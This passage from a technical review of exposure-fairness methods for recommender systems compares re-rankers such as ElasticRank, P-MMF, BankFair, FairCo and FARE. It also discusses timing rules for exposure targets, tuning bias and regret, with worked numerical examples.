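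Xu and colleagues used this average to compare their own method, ElasticRank, with others at nearly equal quality. They tuned most of the methods to about 99% of the original list's NDCG, reasoning that platforms can accept a 1% loss. ElasticRank was the fairest of these methods in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three datasets and three list lengths. The exception was ten-item lists of Amazon music, where a method called Welf was fairer but had a lower NDCG, 0.968 against 0.994.

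However, the matching was loose, with NDCG ranging from 0.954 to 0.995. This doesn't matter for five-item lists on Steam, because ElasticRank had the best quality and fairness of the matched methods. For five-item lists on Amazon music, ElasticRank scored 0.9905 on NDCG and −2.439 on fairness, while P-MMF scored 0.9916 and −2.452. Neither was better on both measures, and P-MMF might have matched ElasticRank's fairness if its NDCG had been lowered to the same level.

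### Spread, tuning and failed runs

A small average gain means little unless readers know how much it varies between sessions. The Steam test data in the P-MMF paper are enough for only about 23 sessions of 256 users. Suppose P-MMF's advantage over the best competitor varied between sessions with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The standard error of the average would then be 0.6 points, so the reported gain of 1.0% for 20-item lists could easily be due to chance. The P-MMF paper gives only averages, so readers cannot check this. The elasticity paper reports that its gains are statistically significant but doesn't show how much they vary.

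Researchers should run all methods on the same sessions and report the spread of the differences between methods, since some sessions are harder for every method. They should also repeat each session with its users in different orders, because a method that adjusts to past exposure may produce different lists when the order changes.

Unequal tuning can produce a gain of similar size. Suppose all settings of two methods are equally good, but their measured results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of 20 settings will appear about 1.9% better than it is, and the best of five about 1.2% better. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and five of an older one gives the new method an advantage of 0.7 points, as large as some of the gains in the P-MMF table. Xu and colleagues also tuned the competing methods on W, but they do not report how many settings they tried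 for each. Their curves have the same weakness, because they kept only the points with the best results.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on one group of sessions and comparing the methods on another. They should also report how many settings they tried and which measure they used for tuning. A method tuned for the weighted sum may do badly in a comparison at equal fairness only because nobody looked for its best setting at that level of fairness.

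Finally, a comparison should include the methods that failed, because a platform choosing a method needs this information as much as it needs the scores. The elasticity paper reports results for three methods that it exempts from the 99% quality level. One of them, TaxRank, was far fairer than ElasticRank on five-item lists of Amazon music but had an NDCG of only 0.71. Rampisela and colleagues state that they left out some re-rankers that could not handle their larger datasets.

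Comparisons also need to account for sessions in which a method misses its exposure targets. Suppose one method meets its targets in 60 of 100 sessions, with an average quality of 97% in those sessions, and another meets them in all 100, with an average of 95%. If researchers average quality only over successful sessions, the first method looks better, but its 40 failures may be the sessions in which meeting the targets would have reduced relevance the most. A fair comparison therefore reports the percentage of all sessions within tolerance, the size of the shortfalls in the rest, and the quality in both groups.

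## When in a session the target has to be met

Whether a session meets its target also depends on when the platform checks. A group with a target of 10% may have received 4% of the slots filled by noon and 10% of those filled by midnight. The session then fails if the target applies all day but passes if it applies only at midnight. Earlier checks give producers exposure sooner, but they leave the recommender less freedom to wait for users who suit the producers' items.

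### Four timing rules

Suppose each of T users receives a list of L items, and a group has a target share ρ with a tolerance ε. The table gives the minimum the group must receive under four rules. The example has 500 users with six slots each and a target of 10% with no tolerance.

| When the target applies | Minimum for the group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In every list | ρ(1 − ε)L slots in each list | 0.6 slots, so one in each list |
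| After every user | ρ(1 − ε)Lu slots in the first u lists | 60 slots after 100 users, 120 after 200 |
| Only at the horizon | ρ(1 − ε)LT slots in total | 300 slots after 500 users |
| In each window of W users | ρ(1 − ε)LW slots per window | 60 slots in every 100 users |

A session that meets the target in every list also satisfies the other three rules. A session that meets it after every user meets it at the horizon, but not necessarily in every window, because a group that received too much early on can receive nothing later. The window rule is the same as the rule for every list when the window is one user long, and the same as the rule for the horizon when it is T users long.

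### Deriving a rule that works user by user

Rio and colleagues start from the horizon rule, which requires each group's final share Eₖ to be at least ρₖ(1 − ε). A recommender can't apply this rule directly while it serves user 20 of 500, because the final share depends on users who have not arrived. Rio and colleagues therefore derive a stepwise rule that uses only the current and earlier lists.

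Let N(1:u) be the number of slots in the first u lists and Nₖ(1:u) the number that went to group k. The stepwise rule requires the group's share so far to reach the target after every user:

Nₖ(1:u) / N(1:u) ≥ ρₖ(1 − ε)

Multiplying by N(1:u) and separating the current list from the earlier ones gives:

Nₖ(1:u−1) + Nₖ(u) ≥ [N(1:u−1) + N(u)] × ρₖ(1 − ε)

Moving everything to the left gives a sum of two balances:

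[Nₖ(u) − N(u)ρₖ(1 − ε)] + [Nₖ(1:u−1) − N(1:u−1)ρₖ(1 − ε)] ≥ 0

The first bracket is the group's surplus or deficit in the current list, and the second is its balance from all earlier lists. With a target of 10% and six slots, the group is due 0.6 slots per list. If the first list includes one of the group's items, the group has a surplus of 0.4. That is less than the 0.6 due in the second list, so the second list must include another item, which raises the surplus to 0.8. The third list then needs none.

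A session that meets the stepwise rule also meets the horizon rule, because the two rules are identical when u = T. However, a session can meet the horizon rule without meeting the stepwise rule. For example, if two users get one slot each, the target is 50%, and the group appears only in the second list, the session meets the target at the horizon but breaks the stepwise rule after the first user.

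### One session in several orders

Suppose a session has four users with two slots each, and group B must get at least 25% of the slots, or two of the eight. Without this rule, every user gets two items from group A with scores of 0.90 and 0.80, for a session total of 6.80. Each user's candidate pool also contains one B item. Replacing the second A item with it lowers the total by 0.10 for user 1, 0.40 for user 2, 0.05 for user 3 and 0.20 for user 4.

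A platform that knew all four users in advance would show the B items to users 1 and 3. The loss would be 0.15, so relative quality (total quality with the target divided by total quality without it) would be 97.8%. If every list had to meet the target, each would need half a slot for B, which rounds up to one. All four users would then see a B item, the loss would be 0.75, and B would get twice its target.

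The stepwise rule requires one B slot by the end of the first user's list and a second by the end of the third user's. If the recommender gives each user the best list that the rule allows, the first and third users to arrive see the B items, whoever they are. The table compares three arrival orders. Its results for the window rule assume that the platform knows both users in each window of two.

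| When the target applies | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 2, 1, 4, 3 | Order 1, 3, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every list | 0.75 lost (89.0%) | 0.75 lost (89.0%) | 0.75 lost (89.0%) |
| After every user | 0.15 lost (97.8%) | 0.60 lost (91.2%) | 0.50 lost (92.6%) |
| In each window of two | 0.15 lost (97.8%) | 0.15 lost (97.8%) | 0.25 lost (96.3%) |
| At the horizon, with foresight | 0.15 lost (97.8%) | 0.15 lost (97.8%) | 0.15 lost (97.8%) |

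In the order 2, 1, 4, 3, most of the loss comes from the stepwise rule. User 2 arrives first and must see a B item. Even if the rest of the sequence were known in advance, the platform could only reduce the loss from 0.60 to 0.50, by showing the second B item to user 1 instead of user 4.

Over all 24 possible orders, relative quality under the stepwise rule averages 94.5% and ranges from 91.2% to 97.8%. A test therefore needs several arrival orders. Rio and colleagues average their results over five sessions with different random seeds. Chance matters less in sessions with hundreds of users, but shuffling may still give a misleading result if morning and evening users have different tastes. A platform with such users should also test the orders in which they really arrive.

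Even the rounding convention can affect which orders do well. If the stepwise rule rounds each requirement down, B needs its slots only after the second and fourth users. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 then loses 0.60, while 2, 1, 4, 3 loses 0.15.

### When rules for every list help nobody

In the four-user session, requiring every list to meet the target at least gave B more exposure. But Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021) prove in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* that such rules can reduce relevance without increasing any item's total exposure.

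The proof uses a family of examples. Suppose there are ten items and ten users with one slot each. Each user values a different item at 1 and the other nine at 1/9. If everyone sees their favourite, each item appears once, so exposure is already equal. A rule that requires equal expected exposure in every ranking forces the recommender to show each user each item with a probability of 10%. The average value per user then falls from 1 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.20, a loss of 80%. No producer gains anything, because each item still appears once on average. With more users and items, the loss approaches 100%.

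A rule that makes exposure proportional to relevance within every ranking is less harmful. Each user then sees their favourite half the time, and the average value is 0.56. (The paper's formula gives 0.61, but the probabilities in its proof add up to more than 1.)

The example is deliberately extreme because every user has a different favourite, so a session-wide target doesn't reduce relevance at all. Rules that apply to each list also have a practical advantage, because the system can compute each ranking without a shared count. Do and colleagues accept that such rules may be meaningful in some contexts. A list of applicants for a single job is a plausible case, since being shown to other employers doesn't compensate an applicant for being left off that list.

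### A tolerance that tightens over time

Rio and colleagues point out that their stepwise rule may be stricter than it needs to be, because early users could get better lists if the groups caught up later. They therefore propose a tolerance that starts wide and narrows:

ε(t) = ε × (1 + ((T − t)/T)^α)

Here t is the number of users so far. The tolerance starts at almost 2ε and falls to ε at the horizon. With ε = 10% and α = 2, it is about 20% at the start, 12.5% halfway through and 10% at the end. A larger α makes it fall sooner, and an infinite α keeps it at ε throughout.

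In their experiments, relaxing the tolerance mainly helped an exact optimisation method find solutions where it had failed with a fixed tolerance. They tried three sets of targets on each of three datasets. The method failed on five of the nine combinations with the fixed tolerance and solved all nine with the relaxed one (α = 2). One of the five used restaurants and other businesses from the review site Yelp, with targets of 25%, 35% and 40% for three popularity groups. The reported quality was 0.00 with the fixed tolerance and 0.89 with the relaxed one.

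The 0.00 marks a failure to find a solution, not lists of zero quality, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure how much the relaxed tolerance improves quality. In the four cases that both versions solved, average quality was the same or 0.03 higher with the relaxed tolerance, a small difference compared with the variation between sessions.

If the bundles had six items, the smaller of the two sizes in the experiments, the need to round up to whole items is enough to explain all five failures. With a tolerance of 10%, the first Yelp user's bundle must contain at least 1.35, 1.89 and 2.16 items from the three groups. These minimums round up to two, two and three, a total of seven items, which is one more than the bundle holds. With a tolerance of almost 20%, the minimums are about 1.20, 1.68 and 1.92, so two items from each group fill the bundle exactly. The same calculation correctly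 predicts which of the nine combinations fail with the fixed tolerance.

If ε is zero, the formula keeps the tolerance at zero, so the strictest targets are not relaxed early in the session. With any tolerance below 100%, every group with a positive target must still get at least one slot in the first list. The stepwise rule therefore has no solution if there are more such groups than places in the list. Rounding each requirement down to a whole number of slots would fix this and would leave each group less than one slot short at any point, which hardly matters in a session of 3,000 slots.

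### Quiet days and busy days

A fixed number of appearances takes up a larger share of the slots when fewer users arrive. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a producer must appear four times in each period and each user sees five items, so the guarantee takes up 27% of the slots with three users and 40% with two. Guaranteeing a fixed share of the slots mostly avoids this problem because the number owed falls when fewer users arrive.

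Ye and colleagues argue that the expected loss of accuracy is inversely proportional to the number of users. Their proof assumes that traffic affects how often a guarantee reduces accuracy, but not by how much. In practice, traffic probably affects both.

In the earlier example, ten users had one slot each and two of them preferred producer B. If B is owed four appearances a day, the platform must switch the two users with the smallest score gaps, 0.02 and 0.04, which loses 0.006 per user. If only every second user on that list arrives, one of the five prefers B, and the platform must switch three others, with gaps of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.20, to reach four. The loss is then 0.06 per user, ten times as much.

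BankFair, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, moves some of the obligation from quiet days to busy ones. It treats the task as a bankruptcy problem, in which creditors' claims exceed the estate available to pay them. The estate is the exposure that a producer is still owed, and each remaining day is a creditor with a claim proportional to its predicted traffic. To divide the estate, BankFair uses the Talmud rule, which works in two ways:

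- If the estate is at most half of the total claims, every day gets the same amount, except that no day gets more than half its claim.
- If the estate is larger, every day falls short of its claim by the same amount, except that no day gets less than half its claim.

Suppose a producer is owed 400 appearances over three days with claims of 100, 200 and 300.

| Method of division | Quiet day | Average day | Busy day |
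|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 133 | 133 | 133 |
| In proportion to traffic | 67 | 133 | 200 |
| Talmud rule | 50 | 125 | 225 |

The Talmud rule can also favour quiet days when the producer is owed less. If the producer were owed only 200 appearances, the rule would assign 50, 75 and 75, giving the quiet day 50 instead of the 33 it would get in proportion to traffic. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues set the total claims at between one and two times the amount owed, so each producer starts in the range where the rule favours busy days or matches proportional division. At the start of each day, BankFair forecasts the remaining traffic, subtracts the exposure already delivered from the amount owed and divides the remainder again.

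The test of BankFair used 16 days of the KuaiRand-1K data. Each of 174 producers was owed 1,000 appearances, which together make up about a tenth of all slots if lists have ten items. With relevance scores from the NCF model, BankFair's lists had an average NDCG of 0.996 against the original lists, and 0.24% of users fell below the floor of 0.95. Every producer reached the 1,000-appearance minimum.

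Two simpler ways of dividing the minimum, with the rest of the system unchanged, show how much the timing contributed. Division in proportion to predicted traffic also met every producer's minimum but left 5.9% of users below the floor. A cruder method, which assigned half the minimum to each day with above-average traffic and nothing to the others, left 49% of users below the floor and 3% of producers short. The comparison slightly favours BankFair because Ye and colleagues tuned the size of the claims, and at both ends of the range they tried, the initial division is proportional. The near-perfect result also depends on the scoring model. With scores from the BPR model, BankFair still met every producer's minimum but left 11.8% of users below the floor.

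*Regret-aware Re-ranking for Guaranteeing Two-sided Fairness and Accuracy in Recommender Systems* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result for the same method. On the day with the highest average accuracy in a month of KuaiRand-1K data, the average was above the required minimum, but about 41% of users were below it. That day fell just before the test period of the 2024 paper, and the difference in results is so large that other settings probably differed too.

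The revised method, BankFair+, assumes that dissatisfaction grows faster than the loss of accuracy, so it puts more weight on avoiding very poor lists. It also makes the limits on accuracy and exposure flexible, since a strict minimum accuracy for every user can conflict with the producers' guarantees and leave no solution. BankFair+ outperformed the methods it was compared with on two datasets.

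Moving exposure between days can also change how much income it brings, a problem Li, Yang and colleagues raise about exposure targets in general. A platform could limit this effect by setting separate minimums for weekdays and weekends and applying the Talmud rule within each.

### What a running average hides

Three sessions can give a group the same final share of slots and still treat it very differently. In the table, each session has 500 users with six slots each, and group B's target is 10% of the slots. B finishes all three sessions with 300 slots. In the second session, it gets 20% of the slots for the first 250 users and none afterwards. In the third, it gets none until the last 50 users, who see only its items.

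| When B appears | Final share | Users after whom the running share is below 10% | Longest run of users who see no B item | Windows of 100 users with less than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly throughout | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| First half only | 10% | 0 | 250 | 50% |
| Last 50 users only | 10% | 499 | 450 | 90% |

All three sessions satisfy the horizon rule. The stepwise rule excludes the third but allows the second, in which B is absent for half the session while its early surplus runs down. Only a check on windows or on the longest gap detects that absence.

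The third session is an extreme case of a late rush to meet the target, which some methods make more likely. In one of their methods, Chinta and colleagues divide the correction by the time remaining, so the same deficit produces a correction ten times as large with a tenth of the session left as at the start. Early lists stay close to the model's uncorrected rankings, but users who arrive near the deadline bear more of the loss in recommendation quality. If the deadline falls at the same hour every day, these may often be the same people.

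A running average also responds more slowly as the session gets longer. Suppose B has had exactly 10% of the slots when a model update cuts its current share to 5%. With a tolerance of 5%, the alarm goes off when the running share drops below 9.5%. If the update comes after 1,000 users, the alarm goes off about 110 users later. If it comes after 10,000, the delay is about 1,110 users. In both cases, B receives half of what it is due during the delay.

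Counting missing slots instead of percentages avoids the delay. With six slots per user, a gap of one percentage point is 6 missing slots after 100 users and 600 after 10,000. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), a paper on matching people with one another, describes a correction of this kind in FairCo, a ranking method from 2020. FairCo measures each candidate's average exposure relative to merit and multiplies the gap by the number of steps so far, so the correction keeps growing if the gap persists, even when the average hardly changes.

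### Resets and rolling windows

For a platform that runs indefinitely, Rio and colleagues suggest resetting the count to zero every T users. A reset after 250 users would expose the problem in the second session, because B would have 20% in the first window and nothing in the second. However, a reset erases shortfalls as well as surpluses. If a group ends a window 40 slots short, it loses those slots unless the platform adds them to the next window. A paid contract should therefore carry shortfalls forward, whether or not it also carries surpluses forward.

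Fixed windows also allow long gaps across their boundaries. Suppose B is due 60 slots in every 100 users. It could fill the first ten lists of one window and the last ten of the next. Both windows would meet the target, but 180 users in a row would see none of B's items. With a rolling window, which always covers the most recent 100 users, B would miss the target during that gap. It could meet the target throughout only if it were never absent for more than 90 users in a row.

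The length of the window should depend on how long producers can wait. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* argues that fair exposure helps keep people on a platform only when it happens to match what they need to stay. A seller who must pay rent each month can wait longer than a news publisher.

Very short windows produce false alarms. If a lottery gives B each slot with a probability of 10%, a window of 20 users contains 12 of B's items on average. Chance alone will put B more than 20% below its target in about 23% of such windows, but in fewer than one in 1,000 windows of 500 users. A platform that uses short windows should therefore either allow a wider tolerance or compare the number of violations with the number a lottery would produce.

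Along with the final F, a test should report the share of time in violation and the time to reach the target, which is the number of users after which a group's share comes within tolerance and stays there. In the second session in the table, B reaches its target at once under the running share, and the session spends no time in violation. Both measures are more informative with rolling windows, half of which are in violation.

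Sudden changes in exposure can also harm producers, even when they receive enough exposure overall. Patro, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Fairness in Two-Sided Market Platforms*, measured exposure in each period while a platform replaced its recommender. In three tests on Amazon and Google Local data, an immediate switch changed exposure by more than 100% for between 69% and 99% of items. A sudden loss can threaten a business, and a sudden gain can bring more orders than it can handle.

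Patro and colleagues spread the switch over ten periods and measured the largest change in any one period, as a fraction of the change from an immediate switch. Ten equal steps would give 10%. Their best method achieved 12% when they changed the recommendation model on the Amazon data. Gradually blending the old relevance scores with the new ones gave 95%, because the top items changed almost completely in the first step. A platform that raises a group's exposure target could use the same measure to check that the transition is gradual. It would still need to measure the shortfall in each period, because the exposure of a group that never receives any doesn't change.

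## Methods that steer exposure as users arrive

A recommender that has to meet an exposure target by the horizon needs a rule for choosing the next list based on past exposure. The published rules differ mainly in what they record and how strongly they respond to a shortfall. In a simple example, producers A and B each have a target of 50%, every user gets one slot, and A's item always scores 0.05 higher than B's. Ranking by relevance gives A every slot. Alternating the two producers would meet the target but lower the average score per user by 0.025 points.

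### A hard constraint and a lottery

Rio and colleagues developed four methods for recommending bundles. Their exact method is an integer program that finds the best bundle in the candidate pool. It has a yes-or-no variable for each item and another for each pair, because compatibility depends on pairs. The number of pair variables rises from 1,225 for a pool of 50 items to 19,900 for a pool of 200. The stepwise rule is a constraint in the program, so the only information required from earlier lists is each group's surplus or deficit. If no bundle satisfies the constraint, the program returns nothing, as it would for the first user in the case of A and B.

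F3R (Fair Randomized Round Robin) keeps no record of past exposure. For each place in the bundle, it picks a group at random, with probability equal to the group's target share, and adds the item from that group that most improves the bundle. With probability ε, it instead adds the best item from any group.

A group with target ρ that is never picked in these free choices receives an average share of ρ(1 − ε), which is the minimum that a tolerance of ε allows. Chance then leaves the group below that minimum in about half of all sessions. Even without free choices, a group with a 10% target would end up more than 5% short of its target in about 17% of sessions with 3,000 slots. Halving the typical relative error takes four times as many users.

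Rio and colleagues tested their methods on MovieLens, Yelp and Amazon data, with bundles of six or 12 items and five sessions per setting. With the same candidate pool, the integer program gave the best quality for a given level of fairness whenever it found a solution. F3R usually reached its target, but it could fall short on Yelp and Amazon when ε was close to zero. These datasets limit how many items of one type a bundle may contain, so the pool sometimes ran out of permitted items from the group F3R had drawn. They did not compare their methods with fairness methods from other papers.

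### Adding the exposure gap to quality

FairWG (Fairness-Weighted Greedy) starts each bundle with the user's most relevant item. It then adds one item at a time, choosing the item with the highest value of:

quality of the bundle with the item + λ × (target share − share so far)

The second term raises the value of items from groups below their targets and lowers the value of items from groups above theirs. The weight λ sets how much quality the method trades to bring groups closer to their targets.

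The rule for the first item limits which targets FairWG can reach. Suppose one of two groups supplies every user's most relevant item. With six items per bundle, that group receives at least 16.7% of the slots. If its target is 10%, the other group gets at most 83.3% instead of 90%, so the fairness score F cannot exceed 0.93, however large λ is.

A fixed weight also leaves a permanent shortfall, because the correction shrinks as the gap closes and A's item wins again before the shares are equal. If we ignore the rule for the first item, B appears only when the fairness term favours it by more than 0.05, which requires B's share to be below 0.5 − 0.025/λ. B's share therefore settles at 25% with a λ of 0.1, giving an F of 0.50, and at 45% with a λ of 0.5, giving an F of 0.90.

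The right λ depends on how much better A's items are, which the platform may not know in advance and which may change. Rio and colleagues note that finding it can take several rounds of trial and error. AdaFairWG therefore adjusts the weight after every user:

- If F is below 1 − ε, it doubles λ.
- If F is above 1 − ε/2, it halves λ.
- If F lies between these limits, it leaves λ unchanged.

With a tolerance of 10%, the weight stays fixed while F is between 0.90 and 0.95. For A and B, any λ between 0.5 and 1 keeps F in that range, so the platform only has to state its tolerance.

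### The 500-user runs

Rio and colleagues ran AdaFairWG for 500 users on each dataset, with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. F settled just above the required 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. This fits the update rule, because F is low at the start of a session, when some groups have hardly appeared, and the weight stops rising as soon as F reaches the permitted range.

The runs are good evidence that the method can find a suitable weight by itself within a few hundred users. But they cannot show how it behaves over 10,000 or 100,000 users, because the running share changes more slowly as more users arrive. Suppose a group with a 10% target is at an F of 0.95 after 500 users with six slots each. It could then receive no slots for 27 users before F fell below 0.90 and the weight began to rise. At the same F after 10,000 users, it could receive none for 555. The method might therefore alternate between long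 periods of too much and too little exposure while F stayed within the tolerance.

The runs also don't cover targets that cannot be met. If a group's items rarely enter the candidate pool, F stays below 1 − ε and the weight λ doubles with every user, growing about a thousandfold in ten users. AdaFairWG then chooses the items for every place after the first almost entirely for fairness, so users get worse recommendations and the group still misses its target. A platform could prevent this by capping λ, and could treat a weight that stays at the cap as a warning.

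Finally, the users came from a fixed dataset. Changing the model or the users' tastes halfway through a test would show how quickly the weight adapts.

### FairCo and the growing correction

FairCo, whose correction keeps growing while a gap persists, avoids the permanent shortfall without changing its weight. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, designed it as a control system, much like a thermostat. The group with the highest ratio of average exposure to merit (the average relevance of its items) gets no correction. Items from every other group get a higher score:

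new score = relevance + λ × number of users so far × gap to the highest ratio

Multiplying by the number of users turns a gap in average exposure into a gap in accumulated exposure. Suppose the platform uses the 50% targets for A and B in place of merit and sets λ to 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments. B then gets a bonus of 0.02 for each appearance by which A leads. Once A is three ahead, the bonus is 0.06 and B gets the slot. From then on the two alternate, with A always two or three ahead. B has 49% of the slots after 100 users and 49.9% after 1,000.

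Morik and colleagues prove that the disparity between groups falls in proportion to 1/(number of users), for any positive λ and however unfair the session was when FairCo started. The proof assumes that merits are fixed and that a group ranked above another receives at least as much exposure relative to its merit. The second condition excludes targets that the list cannot meet. For example, if two items always appear together in a two-place list with logarithmic position weights, the lower one receives 39% of the exposure, so no ordering can reduce either item's share to 10%.

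The value of λ still matters in a session of limited length. With a λ of 0.001, A would need to lead by 26 appearances before B got a slot. With a very large λ, the appearance count determines almost every list, so B's items go to whoever arrives next instead of to users they suit. Morik and colleagues also warn that a high value can make exposure oscillate.

FairCo can learn merit from clicks during the session. It corrects for the extra attention that top positions get with the same kind of reweighting used in counterfactual estimates from logs. For example, a click at a position that half of users examine counts as two clicks.

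Morik and colleagues tested this on simulated news readers. In each trial, a site ranked 30 real articles with known political leanings for users whose own leanings determined what they wanted to read. The site did not personalize the ranking but updated it after each visit. Relevance estimates from raw clicks stayed off by about 0.25, while the error of the corrected estimates approached zero. Accurate estimates alone did little for fairness, but FairCo reduced unfairness substantially and lowered NDCG only slightly.

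In another test, a block of right-leaning users arrived first, followed by an equal block of left-leaning users and then a balanced mix. After 3,000 users, FairCo was the only method with low unfairness whatever the size of the blocks. This result is useful for platforms whose morning and evening users differ, although the later users had time to offset the early imbalance. FairCo also did about as well as a linear program adapted from Singh and Joachims, which recomputed the ranking probabilities as users arrived.

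These news experiments used a version of FairCo that makes clicks proportional to merit, while the proof covers the version that controls exposure. The experiments support the general approach but do not test how precisely FairCo would meet a contract for fixed shares of slots.

### FARE and the time remaining

FARE, the JPMorganChase method described by Chinta and colleagues, borrows an idea from automated trading, where one program forecasts prices and another spreads a large order over the day. In FARE, the click model makes the forecasts and a separate layer spreads exposure over the session. Before ranking the categories for each user, FARE adds a correction to each category's predicted click score:

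correction = gain × (target share − share so far) × uncertainty ÷ time remaining

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the model's prediction. FARE then draws a random score around each corrected prediction and sorts the categories by these scores.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the unit of time. The paper's appendix counts the remaining time in impressions, and the synthetic test has 100,000 of them. With the paper's gain of 2, a category that has 11.5% of the top slots instead of 20% and an uncertainty of 0.63 would get an initial correction of about 0.000001. The five categories' average predictions range from 0.35 to 0.75, so a correction this small would have no effect until the last few users, and the experiments must have used a different scale. Dividing by the fraction of the session remaining, which the paper's learned policies receive as an input, gives a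 more plausible initial correction of 0.11. An implementation of FARE would need to use that fraction or retune the gain.

The table compares FARE, with time measured as a fraction, with FairWG and FairCo. It gives the correction for a gap of one percentage point, relative to the correction for the same gap after the first 10% of users. The weights and uncertainty stay constant.

| Share of users served | FairWG | FairCo | FARE |
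|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 | 90 |

Even FARE's strong reaction at the end of a session may come too late. In a session of 100,000 slots, a gap of one percentage point after 99% of the slots have been filled is 990 missing appearances, with only 1,000 slots left.

Chinta and colleagues also trained two neural networks to choose the corrections. One learned by evolution, which makes random changes to the network and favours those that do well over a whole session. The other used a policy-gradient method, which estimates which individual decisions improved the result. The synthetic test covered 10,000 simulated users over ten days, and the KuaiRand-Pure test covered 8,614 users over four days. Each of the five categories had a target of 20% of the top slots. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

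| Method | Total deviation, synthetic | Estimated loss, synthetic | Total deviation, KuaiRand | Estimated loss, KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.247 | 0% | 0.122 | 0% |
| FARE's formula | 0.024 | 2.64% | 0.010 | 0.19% |
| Network trained by evolution | 0.034 | 2.79% | 0.099 | 0.06% |
| Network trained by policy gradient | 0.155 | 1.50% | 0.089 | 0.10% |
| Hard quota | 0.073 | 9.89% | – | – |
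| Always the most underexposed category | 0.000 | 11.74% | – | – |

The formula cut the deviation by about 90% on both datasets, and the category with the smallest share ended with 19.3% of the top slots in the synthetic data and 19.7% on KuaiRand. The learned policies were less reliable. The evolved policy nearly matched the formula on synthetic data but removed only 19% of the deviation on KuaiRand. The policy-gradient network did poorly on both, and its results varied widely between seeds. Chinta and colleagues suggest that training did not identify which decisions had helped, since one decision late in a long session hardly changes the cumulative shares.

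Unequal targets were harder to meet. When the categories the model ranked lowest had the highest targets, the formula reduced the deviation from 0.547 to 0.116, at an estimated loss of 5.31%. The category with a target of 25% received 22.8%, which gives an F of 0.91.

The estimated losses probably exaggerate FARE's advantage over the hard quota. The hard quota changed the top category in only 23% of lists, which suggests that it started from the same random draws as the uncorrected ranking. It is therefore penalized whenever it demotes a category whose draw was high by chance. FARE avoids this penalty because it makes new draws and sorts them from highest to lowest.

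On KuaiRand, as on the synthetic data, FARE changed the top category about as often as it differs between two independent draws from the uncorrected system (79.8% against 79.6% of lists). The network trained by evolution changed it in 79.5% of lists but barely improved fairness, so this measure is of very little use for judging how much a method disturbs the rankings.

It is also unclear how much the uncertainty term contributes. Average uncertainty in the synthetic data ranges only from 0.59 to 0.71 across categories, so the term affects them all about equally. When Chinta and colleagues multiplied the predicted variances by factors from 0.25 to 4, FARE still reduced the deviation, but this doesn't isolate the term's contribution, because higher uncertainty has the same effect on the formula as a higher gain. Replacing each category's uncertainty with a constant would test that contribution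 directly, and they list this as future work.

The formula failed when a second goal was given a large weight. Chinta and colleagues assigned the five categories to three topics and added a bonus for showing different topics near the top. With a small weight on this bonus, the exposure deviation fell to 0.010. With the largest weight, it rose to 0.632, far worse than with no correction, while the average number of topics near the top rose only from 2.38 to 2.47. The network trained by evolution kept the deviation to 0.088 at the largest weight because its training took both goals into account. A platform that adds FARE to a system with other re-ranking rules should therefore test all the rules together.

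FARE only had to order five categories in these experiments. Choosing ten items from a catalogue of thousands is a different problem, because a producer can be left off the list altogether. Chinta and colleagues call the lack of a comparison with FairCo their most significant omission. FairCo could run on the same data, using the target shares in place of merit.

### Prices for exposure

P-MMF, the max-min method that Xu and colleagues published in 2023, subtracts a provider-specific penalty from each item's relevance score and shows the items with the highest adjusted scores. After each user, it updates the penalties so that those of underexposed providers fall relative to the others. It blends each update with the previous one to smooth out the changes.

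A price can stay in place after the exposure gap closes, while a correction based only on the current gap disappears. A's price can rise until it cancels A's 0.05 advantage in relevance. A and B can then share the slots evenly, without the lasting shortfall in exposure that a gap-based correction would need. The method needs one price per producer, however many items each producer has.

P-MMF also uses its provider weights as ceilings on exposure, setting each slightly above the provider's proportional share of the slots. With ten-item lists, a session of 256 users has 2,560 slots. In the Yelp data, the providers are 23 cities, and each city's ceiling is 4.3% above its proportional share.

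The ceilings alone keep the overall division of exposure close to proportional, but they don't protect every provider. They allow 2,671 appearances in total, 111 more than there are slots. An average-sized city is due 111 appearances but could end up with about five if every other city reached its ceiling. Ceilings can also delay the correction until the end of the session, when the most relevant providers have reached their ceilings and only the others are left. Prices are meant to prevent both problems by favouring underexposed providers from early on.

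P-MMF resets the prices and ceilings at the end of each session, so it must relearn the prices and does not carry shortfalls forward.

### What low regret promises

Regret measures how far P-MMF falls short of the best solution a platform could find if it knew all the users in advance. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on expected regret that grows with the square root of the number of users, T. The paper writes the objective as an average per user, which cannot keep growing with the session, so the limit is informative only if it refers to the session's total. On that reading, making the session four times as long doubles the limit on total regret and halves the limit per user. The proof assumes that users arrive at random from an unchanging population.

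Xu and colleagues measured regret on the small Yelp sample for which they could compute the best solution, dividing the same users into sessions of different lengths. P-MMF had lower regret than two other online methods, and its regret fell as the sessions became longer, as the theory predicts.

A method can have low regret and still leave a provider below its target, because regret is measured on the weighted sum of relevance and the worst-off provider's exposure ratio. Suppose A and B have catalogues of equal size. With two providers, P-MMF's formula sets each ceiling at 75% of the slots. Raising B's share from 25% to 50% lowers average relevance by 0.0125 and raises the lowest ratio from 0.33 to 0.67. If the fairness weight λ is 0.03, the higher ratio adds only 0.01 to the sum, so the best solution leaves B with 25%, half its target, and a method that finds this solution has zero regret.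 If λ is 0.05, the higher ratio adds 0.017 and the best solution gives B 50%.

A platform with a fixed exposure target would need to set λ high enough for the best solution to meet it, or add the target to the problem as a constraint. It would still have to check the achieved shares, because regret can be small even when exposure falls short of the target if the fairness term is a small part of the sum.

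### Later methods

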